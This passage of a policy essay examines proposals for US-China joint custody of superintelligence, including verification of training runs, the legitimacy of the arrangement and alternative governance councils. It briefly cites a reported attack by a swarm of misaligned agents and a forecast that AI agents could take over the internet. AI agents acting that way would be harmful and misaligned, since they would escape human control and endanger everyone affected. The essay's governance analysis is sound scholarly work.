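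Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, says that Beijing had slowed earlier purchases while officials argued over whether buying the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. So both governments are nervous about the chip sales. The MIRI draft envisages chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely, and Chinese officials would presumably be just as suspicious of an American-designed switch.

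Taiwan is the most dangerous of these disputes. According to Harding, an arms package for the island worth more than $14 billion was still held up in a White House review in September. Trump had earlier called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". A military crisis over Taiwan would probably end any mutual inspections of American and Chinese laboratories. It would also threaten the factories that make most of the world's AI chips. Joint custody would then be least reliable when both governments had the most reason to race.

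### Amodei's call to slow down

The best-known proposal for a slowdown in 2026 came from an American company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

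- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei presented this as a way to gain time without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and warned that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world.

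Chinese officials and commentators focused on those passages. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry took it as proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. That was a strange reading of a private citizen's essay, particularly one that Trump also attacked. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected more fairly that Amodei accepts that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation but recommends restrictions designed to hold China back. Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to compute.

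Amodei's position is consistent. A country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to work on safety, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI to repress people on an unprecedented scale. Someone who fears both a loss of control and Chinese dominance could reasonably want a slowdown that keeps America in front. But China has to agree to it. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get one that binds both sides. Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) complains that Amodei never explains how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

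American critics have also objected to who made the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks why the industry should police itself. Joint custody would at least give the decision to governments, but a leading country that proposed to freeze everyone's position would face the same suspicion.

On 30 November, Amodei set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and still favoured both talks with China and export controls. Parekh reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

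Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably need a deal with China. He would pause AI research first, to gain time and to show Beijing that the offer was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if the negotiations failed. Giving up part of the American lead would be better evidence of sincerity than any speech. But if Beijing simply used the time to catch up, the United States would lose its lead without getting a deal.

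### The two governments on slowing down

Neither government has endorsed a slowdown. In mid-September Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The Chinese foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, interprets both men as rejecting the idea. Guo left slightly more room for a slowdown than Trump did, because he also called on all parties to work together, but he offered no limit on Chinese development.

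Trump's position conflicts with American public opinion. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast.

The two governments agree mostly on stopping other people from misusing AI. In May Bessent described a planned protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". At the September summit Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Such cooperation might be valuable, and it fits the forecast in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) that a narrow agreement was possible and a sweeping one unlikely. However, it would restrain criminals and terrorists while leaving American and Chinese laboratories free to race. Other states might wonder whether joint custody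 would follow the same pattern.

### Arms control between enemies

Defenders of joint custody can accept that the two governments distrust each other but deny that this rules out agreement. Countries that trust each other rarely need arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons while each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other, and they relied on verification rather than trust.

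Two agreements from the spring of 1972 show how much verification matters. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that either side could monitor by satellite. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the treaty did not allow. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years, admitted it in 1989 and then dismantled the radar. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and went on to build a secret germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments began to learn the programme's full scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

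The same two enemies signed both agreements, so trust between them can't explain the difference. The Soviets did violate the missile treaty by building a prohibited radar, but the Americans saw it in time to protest, and one radar did not upset the military balance.

This weakens the second premise of the objection. A government that expects its partner to be tempted to cheat doesn't have to cheat in self-defence if it also expects to catch it. The reply works for AI only if inspectors can catch cheating early enough and both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning.

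### When restraint is the better choice

A small game makes these two conditions more precise. Each government chooses whether to hold back or to race, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better, and these are the payoffs for one government:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, cheating by racing while the other holds back at 3, mutual racing at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. Let *p* be the probability that the other government complies. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so holding back is better only if *p* is above one half. Both governments could therefore sincerely prefer mutual restraint and still race if each thought the other only 40% likely to comply.

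If inspectors always expose cheating, the other side starts racing too and the cheater gains only 1. Racing then yields 1 whatever the other government does, so holding back is better when 4*p* exceeds 1. The necessary probability falls from one half to one quarter, even though neither government has become more honest.

Early detection would also help the betrayed government. If it found out soon enough to catch up, it too might end with 1 instead of 0. The expected payoff from holding back would then be 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is never lower than the payoff from racing. On these assumptions, an inspection system that warns of a violation within days is worth much more than one that proves it a year later.

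The numbers so far assume that each government likes mutual restraint better than a secret victory. "Whoever wins AI, wins!" suggests a different ranking. If successful cheating paid 5, no amount of trust would make restraint the better choice without inspections, since even a government certain of its rival's good faith would prefer to cheat. The next table gives the lowest *p* at which holding back is at least as good as racing, if inspectors catch cheating only some of the time and a government caught cheating gets 1:

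| Chance of catching a cheat | Cheating pays 3 | Cheating pays 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | Never |
| 25% | 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% |

Good inspections therefore matter most when the governments are most ambitious.

The terms of the deal also matter. If a freeze would leave China permanently behind, mutual restraint might be worth only 2 to Beijing. With cheating still worth 3, holding back would be worth 2*p* and racing 1 + 2*p*, so China would always race. Even with perfect inspections, China would hold back only if *p* exceeded one half, twice the confidence it needed before. This illustrates Salib's point numerically and counts against any slowdown meant to preserve an American lead.

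The model's numbers are invented, and its two governments choose only once, whereas real governments can watch each other for years and answer small violations with small penalties. It also treats each country as a single player, although a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge. It leaves out false alarms by inspectors, which could start the race that inspections were meant to prevent. Most importantly, it assigns no payoffs to third states, so the two custodians could each score 4 under a bargain that left everyone else worse off.

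### What inspectors could check today

Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their draft because the parties do not trust each other. The verification tools are still incomplete. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on them, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

Inspectors could already find the largest data centres. A site that draws a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, shows up clearly on satellite images. But a training run of 10^26 operations would be much harder to spot, and Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train. Even at a modest efficiency, such a run would need about 40,000 H100s for ten weeks. The chips and their cooling would draw only about 60 megawatts, which is normal for a large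 commercial data centre.

Knowing what the chips are computing is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in which chips would save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the data and code it used. Inspectors would then rerun a few short stretches of the training from that record to check that one snapshot led to the next. If the developer had trained something else, the results would not match its snapshots.

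The two governments have never tried such a scheme on each other, and it has obvious difficulties. The chips must save their snapshots even if their owner wants to stop them, so the owner has to trust whoever designed the hardware. Inspectors would also need to see valuable code and data, or use methods that check a calculation without revealing it. Much of today's training involves a model attempting problems and learning from its successes, which from outside can look much like a company answering its customers' questions.

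With full access to declared sites, inspectors could probably rule out a very large forbidden training run there. They could give little assurance about a hidden cluster of a few thousand chips, and even less about a handful of researchers looking for a better algorithm. More efficient algorithms keep making dangerous work possible in smaller projects, where inspectors are less likely to catch cheating.

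A prohibition would be the easiest form of custody to check, because inspectors could treat any large unexplained training run as a violation. If each country ran its own project under common rules, inspectors would have to tell permitted from forbidden training inside active laboratories in both countries. A shared project would let each side watch the other at work, but either government could leave and keep everything it had learned.

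### The dilemma for third states

If verification improved until Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia would no longer need to worry that custody would collapse into a secret race. They would instead have reason to worry that the two governments could run superintelligence as a cartel, because custodians who never quarrelled would have little incentive to veto each other's plans or expose each other's abuses.

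Better inspections could even help the United States and China act as a cartel. A cartel has the same problem as an arms treaty, since each member gains by cheating while the others comply. In the 1990s, the companies that fixed the world price of lysine, an additive in animal feed, reported their monthly sales so that none could secretly sell more than its share. Inspectors who could confirm that neither power was building superintelligence alone could also confirm that neither was sharing its benefits with outsiders.

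Third states might therefore prefer the two powers to remain rivals, each with a veto. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* argues that governing AI probably requires near-equality between the United States and China. It points out that the only country to use nuclear weapons did so when no other country had them, and that the superpowers negotiated seriously after each had learned to fear the other.

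During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but its leaders held back because even a much weaker opponent could have destroyed American cities. A rival in AI might have no such protection, because the first country to reach superintelligence might be able to disable the other's forces or computers. A lead of a few months would then matter far more than it did with nuclear weapons, and two nearly equal countries might both hurry.

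Rivalry is more useful once both powers have joined an agreement, because each side's inspectors have strong reason to report a secret training run by the other. A country such as Kenya, which can't monitor either power's laboratories, would benefit from having each power's intelligence service watch the other's, but only if the services publish what they find. A government may keep quiet to protect a source or trade its silence for a concession.

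A veto can also block harmful proposals, but how often it does so depends on how much the two powers disagree. If each would approve a harmful proposal 30% of the time and their judgements were independent, both would approve only 9% of such proposals. If they always agreed, both would approve 30%, and the second veto would block no more harmful proposals than the first.

### Where a mutual veto fails

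A veto can block urgent decisions as well as bad ones. If each power would approve a necessary emergency measure 80% of the time, and their judgements were again independent, both would approve it only 64% of the time. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the United Nations secretary-general appealed for a worldwide ceasefire. The Security Council took more than three months, until 1 July, to support him, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether the resolution should mention the World Health Organization. A similar delay could matter in an AI emergency, since Amodei estimated in September that AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months.

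The harm distrust does depends on what happens when the two sides disagree. A deadlock over lifting a ban leaves the ban in place, but a deadlock over stopping a dangerous laboratory lets it keep running. The rules could therefore let either country order a temporary halt alone, while requiring both to agree before work resumed. Each might be tempted to halt the other's projects for competitive reasons, but would have less reason to do so if any halt applied equally to both countries.

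No voting rule would stop the United States and China from making peace through deals that harm others. In 1907 Britain and Russia, which had competed across Asia for most of a century, divided Persia into a Russian zone, a British zone and a neutral strip between the two, without consulting the Persians. Their distrust of each other did not protect Persia, because a deal over the country was a convenient way to reduce that distrust.

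In DigiChina's forum, Feifei Hung warns that Taiwan's fate increasingly depends on American and Chinese negotiations that exclude it. If Washington wanted China's signature on a custody agreement badly enough, it might offer to reduce arms sales to Taiwan. Either Washington or Beijing could veto such a deal, but both would have a reason to accept it. Liu thinks American allies are also likely to learn of such bargains only after they are made.

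Argentina and Brazil found a better arrangement for their own rivalry. Both had run secretive nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. They also let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reaches its own conclusions about both countries.

Outside inspectors could help address both cheating by one power and collusion between the two. If Washington accused Beijing of cheating, a finding by Indian or Swiss experts would be more credible than one by the CIA. If the two powers colluded, the same experts could tell other countries. Inspectors would need strict secrecy rules because more people would know sensitive details. But they would also need the right to report directly to other states, which they lack under the MIRI draft because it provides for reports to only two governments.

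## Whether other states would recognise the arrangement

Joint custody would need recognition, meaning that other states acknowledge the special role of the United States and China. Bull thought that no country could be a great power without such recognition. India and Switzerland would be unlikely to lend inspectors to an arrangement they thought the two powers had no right to create. No government has yet had to decide whether to grant recognition, but what governments said and did about AI in 2026 gives some idea of how they would decide.

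### Signing, complying and deferring

A state can recognise joint custody by signing the treaty, obeying its rules or deferring to decisions it thinks mistaken, and it may do one of these without the others. The United States has never joined the 1982 convention on the law of the sea, but its navy follows most of the convention's rules on navigation. In 1901 Cuba's constitutional convention granted the United States a right to intervene on the island because American troops would not leave otherwise, and the two countries abolished that right in 1934. The United States still sends Cuba about $4,000 a year in rent for its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, but the Cuban government has refused for decades to cash the cheques.

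Deference is harder to fake than stated recognition. In 2002 the International Court of Justice awarded Cameroon the Bakassi peninsula, which Nigeria occupied. Nigeria objected to the judgment and had a much larger army than Cameroon, but it withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008.

While a threat lasts, a state that submits to it can look just like one that recognises the arrangement's authority. If Brazil signed the MIRI draft to keep its supply of chips, and cancelled a training run because it feared sanctions, it would be submitting. It would be recognising the Executive Council's authority if it also obeyed the Council when inspectors were unlikely to notice a violation. Outsiders can rarely observe such obedience, so the best evidence of recognition comes from governments that could refuse without much risk.

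### Whether nearly all states would join

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could draw in nearly all other states. A defender of joint custody could build on that forecast:

1. Together, the two powers can offer other states protection and access to AI, and can make refusal expensive.
2. Nearly every state will join if refusing costs more than joining.
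3. A state that joins recognises the leaders' authority.
4. So nearly every state would recognise joint custody.

Scher and colleagues rely only on something like the first two premises, and the Cuban case is enough to sink the third.

The first premise holds better for the threats than for the rewards. States that joined the agreement in MIRI's draft could keep running existing AI models, but cheap Chinese models have made that less of a reward. The economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) reports in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its V4 Flash model, while GPT-5.5 costs $5. American models' share of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, fell from about 70% to nearly 30% in a year. Many Chinese models also have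 open weights, so a country could download them and keep using them without joining the agreement. Access to chips is a better inducement because chips can't be downloaded.

States can take decades to join a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, but Brazil joined only in 1998 and Cuba in 2002. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires parties to destroy their chemical weapons and restricts trade in some chemicals with non-parties, grew faster. It had 87 parties when it took effect in 1997, four years after opening for signature. Even that pace would be too slow if, as MIRI estimates, a joint American and Chinese pause would hold for only a couple of years without controls on everyone else.

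A frightening event could speed up recognition. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Nations Security Council ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime. But governments had already agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when they joined the United Nations, and they have made no such promise to the United States and China.

Scher and colleagues' forecast of signatures may still prove right in the long run if the United States and China act together. A ban would not need nearly all states to join at the start, since most have few advanced chips. But the forecast is much less useful for showing that other states would accept the two powers' right to decide.

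### The organisation in Shanghai

China has already invited all countries to join an AI organisation, though one far more modest than joint stewardship of superintelligence. Foreign Minister Wang Yi extended the invitation on 17 June, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). That day the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, were finishing a summit in France where they had discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models.

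Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). García Herrero gives the date as 29 July, but the ministry published its account on the night of the ceremony.

TNW counted 29 founders, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (*29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026), about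 a fifth of the members of the United Nations. The earlier figures add up to 37, so either TNW's count left out China or one more state had signed.

WAICO's announced functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a telecommunications body of mostly former Soviet states. *外交部：将推动世界人工智能合作组织尽早启动运转* (董, 2026) reports that China also wants members to coordinate their development strategies and rules. None of this would empower WAICO to inspect a laboratory or forbid a training run. The organisation was still being set up in November, when China became the first country to ratify the agreement.

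Brazil sent a cabinet minister, Esther Dweck, to the signing (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). But a government can welcome Chinese help with AI without agreeing to obey China on it, so membership is weak evidence that Brazil would recognise joint custody. For some members, it may even be evidence against recognition. Iran signed in the same year that the United States went to war with it, and would presumably be reluctant to give an American official a veto over its research. America's G7 allies would have similar difficulty accepting Chinese inspectors. Joint custody needs both groups to recognise both powers, but the organisations that states joined or discussed in 2026 mostly require trust in only one of them.

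### Europe, Britain, India and the United Nations

García Herrero calls every country except the United States and China the "N-2 group". She argues that neither Washington nor Beijing intends to slow down and that the rest of the world has no part in their conversation. European leaders did try to join it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed pacing AI development in her State of the Union speech on 16 September, and eight EU member states backed a call at the United Nations General Assembly for control of frontier models. Neither the speech nor the call visibly affected the summit in Washington later that month.

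García Herrero expects the two powers to manage their own incidents while Washington leads a club of allies and Beijing leads a club of developing countries. Brussels would be left regulating products it does not make. The European Union already has rules on testing models and reporting incidents, but she argues that rules without leverage are not governance. This is a fair description of the September talks, but it understates what Europe could do, because ASML's machines give the Dutch government some of the leverage she finds missing. Europe's larger problem may be agreeing to use it, since only eight of the Union's 27 members backed the call in New York.

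A state can support a slowdown without recognising the United States and China as its managers. The European states took their call to the General Assembly, where every country has a vote.

Britain has proposed AI principles for all the leading economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call of 30 November for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and Xi says that AI should stay under human control, so agreement on a general text seems possible, but disclosure and independent checks are harder to agree on. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*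 (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law. That order may make other governments slower to commit themselves too.

India used the global AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 to argue for wider access to AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's closing declaration, which is voluntary. India's response to joint custody has to be inferred from its past. It refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered it unequal, and it has sought a permanent seat on the Security Council for decades. A council that included China but not India would revive both grievances. India might view a council more favourably if it had a seat, which would suggest that it objected to its own exclusion rather than to unequal roles as such.

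In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, made up of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Its yearly reports review the evidence but make no policy recommendations and do not cover military AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The vote shows that most governments want a common source of advice on AI and were willing to outvote the United States to get one. They gave up little by doing so, since the panel cannot restrict anybody.

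The other body is a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July. According to TNW, the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. If the two governments had been planning to manage superintelligence together, they would have needed a common position to offer other states.

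### China's position on a "G2"

Joint custody would also require Beijing to accept a role its officials have usually declined. When American commentators proposed in 2009 that a "Group of Two", or G2, should manage the world's problems, Premier Wen Jiabao rejected the idea as baseless and wrong. President Trump revived the name in October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi in South Korea.

In statements on AI in 2026, Chinese officials argued against a G2 without using the term. On 5 June Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that AI is not the exclusive preserve of great powers (曹 and 孙, *外交部：人工智能不是大国专利 更不应滑向竞争对抗*, 2026). In July her colleague Lin Jian said that China has always favoured governing AI within the framework of the United Nations (董). On 23 October Wang Yi said that major countries must set an example in upholding equality, and called for an AI governance structure "based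 on general consensus" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat says Global Governance Initiative increasingly relevant*, 2026).

Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who advises Beijing, argues that a G2 has already emerged in practice and that formalising it would help guarantee peace (Wang, 2026, *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace*). His view shows that the idea is open to discussion in China, but a formal G2 isn't government policy.

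A council of two that other states could join later, on terms the two had set, would not be based on general consensus. But China does accept special roles that a wider body has granted. In the same speech, Wang Yi asked for a Security Council that includes more developing countries and responds faster, and he did not offer to give up China's veto. Joint custody could fit China's stated position if the General Assembly gave the two powers a limited task and could take it back. The MIRI draft would not fit, because no wider body appoints its Council.

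Beijing would also lose credit with developing countries if it changed its mind. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), who want Washington to compete harder in these forums, list Chinese proposals on global AI governance from 2023, 2024 and 2025 in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. They think the proposals win China credit in developing countries even if they have been more performance than substance. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". China would find it difficult to keep doing so while holding one of two seats on a council that refused those countries' training runs.

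Other states would object to the arrangement on grounds that Chinese commentators have already raised against the United States. Asia Times (2026) cites the columnist Chen Xia, who accuses Washington of using the AI talks to push through global rules that would keep other nations at a permanent disadvantage. If China helped to write the rules, a country such as Indonesia could make the same accusation against both China and the United States.

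### A wider council

States that objected to a council of the United States and China might accept one that also included the European Union, India and the African Union. It could keep the MIRI draft's limits and inspections. On recent figures, the five members would account for about 63% of the world's people and two thirds of its output, compared with 21% and 43% for the United States and China alone. The African Union already has a seat in the G20, so there is precedent for a continent sharing one.

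The main merit of a wider council is that it would include people with different stakes. A member from a region that expected little of the profit from superintelligence would have less reason to accept a high risk. Members from countries without frontier laboratories could also judge a dispute between Washington and Beijing without having to rule on their own country's conduct.

Its main weakness is the choice of members. Pakistan would object to India's seat, and Latin American governments would ask why their region had none. Governments have argued for decades over new permanent members of the Security Council, and coalitions of the candidates' regional rivals have helped to block every plan. Decisions on how to vote would also be slow for the European and African seats, because 27 governments would have to agree on the European vote and more than 50 on the African one.

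### A project led by the United States

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a different arrangement, in which the United States shares its lead with allies. Together they would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, and then superintelligence. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier AI training outside the project.

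Votes would be based on investment. With 52% of them, the United States could take most decisions alone. But decisions about the system's goals, its deployment or the release of its weights would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut the centres down and would hold part of the encrypted model, so that the United States could not easily seize the whole project.

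Other countries could buy in. Those that merely agreed to stop frontier training would get cheap access to the models, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the 10% of equity reserved for them. If every country outside the founding group qualified, that 10% would be split among countries with about 90% of the world's population. This is a small share, but the MIRI draft doesn't promise other states any of the profits from a later project.

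Forethought considers such a project more feasible than one led by the United Nations. The project's main merit is that it would check American power in a way that the United States might accept. The model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, in which the United States was the dominant founder but gave up its voting majority. It began with about 61% of the votes, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped any member at 40%.

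The project's main weakness is that China would be outside the founding group. Forethought leaves China out because it assumes the United States would not accept it, and acknowledges that this could lead to racing or conflict. It also calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". States such as Brazil and Indonesia would be choosing between an American monopoly with some outside checks and a joint US-Chinese monopoly with a Chinese veto, and might reasonably want neither.

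### A treaty begun by middle powers

Middle powers could also form a coalition without the United States or China. Their treaty would ban the development of superintelligence and take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. They would cut off AI trade with states that refused to join, then together impose heavier penalties as a state's research became more dangerous, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. As the coalition grew, staying out would do a state more harm, until either the United States or China preferred to join, leaving the other isolated.

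The European Union and India could start such a treaty by themselves, because together they have about 21% of the world's output and 23% of its people. The rich allies (the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia) together have about 30% of output but only 9% of people, so they would need partners in Asia, Africa or Latin America to meet the population threshold.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power on its own can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can keep some real choice over technology. Forethought has described how they might put pressure on Washington by making continued supplies of chips and chipmaking equipment conditional on access to the best American models, and threatening to supply China instead. Later they could demand a slowdown, or switches that would shut down American data centres. Forethought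 concedes that a world with more strong powers could be more prone to war and dangerous competition.

South Korea can threaten to take its business from the United States to China, or the reverse, only while the two are rivals. It would lose that leverage if they shared custody of superintelligence. Middle powers that understood this would have a reason to oppose joint custody, or to negotiate their place in it before Washington and Beijing settled the terms.

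In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that the middle powers can use their position to much effect. He argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. They also depend on the two powers in different ways. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops, while Brazil sells much of its soya and iron ore to China, so either power could draw countries away from a coalition one at a time.

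Middle powers could begin a treaty without anyone's permission, which is the main merit of this approach. Its main weakness is that the first members would bear the heaviest burden while having the least power to change anyone's behaviour, and a leading state that thought it was a year from superintelligence might put up with the sanctions. The members would also have to justify the treaty to outsiders, because Europe and India have no more right than the United States and China to make law for countries that haven't agreed to it. They could refuse to trade with those countries, but their claim to use force would face the same legal objections as the Protective Actions in the MIRI draft.

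### A United Nations body

A United Nations body for AI could work like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors report to a board of 35 governments. The board usually decides by majority, and no member has a veto. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran's nuclear programme to the Security Council. The AI body could license large training runs and inspect data centres everywhere, including in California and Shenzhen.

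The agency's main merit would be that states had authorised it. Nearly every state could help to write its rules and elect its board, so a refusal to license a training run in Brazil would come from a body that Brazil had helped to create. Forethought accepts that a United Nations project would be more legitimate than an American-led one and more likely to include China.

The agency's main weakness would be enforcement against the United States or China. Its board could report a violation in either country, but sanctions and force are matters for the Security Council, where both countries have a veto. The United States would also have to join the agency first, and it voted against a panel that only writes reports.

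### Breadth and action

The best argument for keeping the council small is that acting becomes harder as more governments have to agree. In the earlier example, two powers that each have a veto and an 80% chance of approving a sound measure pass it 64% of the time. Five such members, judging independently, would pass it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Vetoes cause most of that loss. If five members decide by majority, a measure passes when three, four or all five approve, and the probability is

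10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%.

But a council must also reject harmful measures, and a simple majority is worse at this. The next table again assumes that each member has a 30% chance of approving a harmful measure.

| Council and voting rule | Sound measures passed | Harmful measures passed |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, each with a veto | 64% | 9% |
| Five members, each with a veto | 33% | 0.2% |
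| Five members, simple majority | 94% | 16% |
| Five members, four must approve | 74% | 3% |
| Nine members, six must approve | 91% | 3% |

A council of five that needs four votes acts more often and makes fewer mistakes than a council of two in which each member has a veto, and a council of nine that needs six votes does better still on both measures. Widening the council can therefore improve it, provided that no single member can block a decision.

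These results depend on members judging independently. If two of the five always voted with the United States, it would control a simple majority, and the council would approve exactly what the United States approved. China would worry about this more than the United States would, since several likely members are American allies. The calculation also leaves out delay, and nine governments may take longer than two to reach a vote.

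Great powers would resist majority voting even if it worked as well as the table suggests. With five members and a simple majority, about a third of the sound measures that passed would pass over the objection of the United States, China or both. One of those measures might halt a training run on which a government had staked its security. Both countries have rejected outside judgement when much less was at stake. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it over American support for rebels. China declared an international tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea null and void.

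Requiring four votes out of five might be more acceptable. Neither power could block a measure alone, but the two could still do so together. Each would give up its veto in exchange for the other doing the same.

If the United States and China refused any council on which other states could outvote them, a wider council might be unworkable. An adviser could reasonably recommend joint custody on that ground, but it would be a poor justification for the two powers to give other states. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that these parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may be wise to pay, but the kidnapper can't justify his demand this way, because he is the one withholding the child. Washington and Beijing would be in a similar position if they told Brazil that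 only a council of two could work, because their own refusal would be what made a wider one unworkable.

### If other states refuse

Brazil could accept a ban on building superintelligence but reject the United States and China as joint stewards. It might outlaw large training runs at home and admit inspectors from an international agency, but still refuse orders from an American and Chinese council. Under Christiano's version of the consent test, the two powers would have to respect this as a reasonable disagreement. A government that insisted on building its own superintelligence would have a much weaker case.

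Refusals count differently under the other tests of normative legitimacy. On Raz's account, an authority can bind a state that rejects it, so Brazil might be bound if the Council judged training runs better than Brazil could. But refusals by many competent governments would be some evidence that the Council's judgement was not so reliable. Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of democratic consent could still be met if a few states refused, but hardly if India, Brazil and most of Europe all did.

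Whether the arrangement works depends on which states refuse to join rather than on how many. If forty countries with hardly any advanced chips stayed out, inspectors would lose access to few of the world's advanced chips, although the two powers could no longer claim to act with the world's consent. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea stayed out and sold chips and chipmaking equipment to anyone, the ban could fail even with 180 other members. The two powers would therefore be tempted to bargain seriously with a few suppliers and take everyone else's signature for granted.

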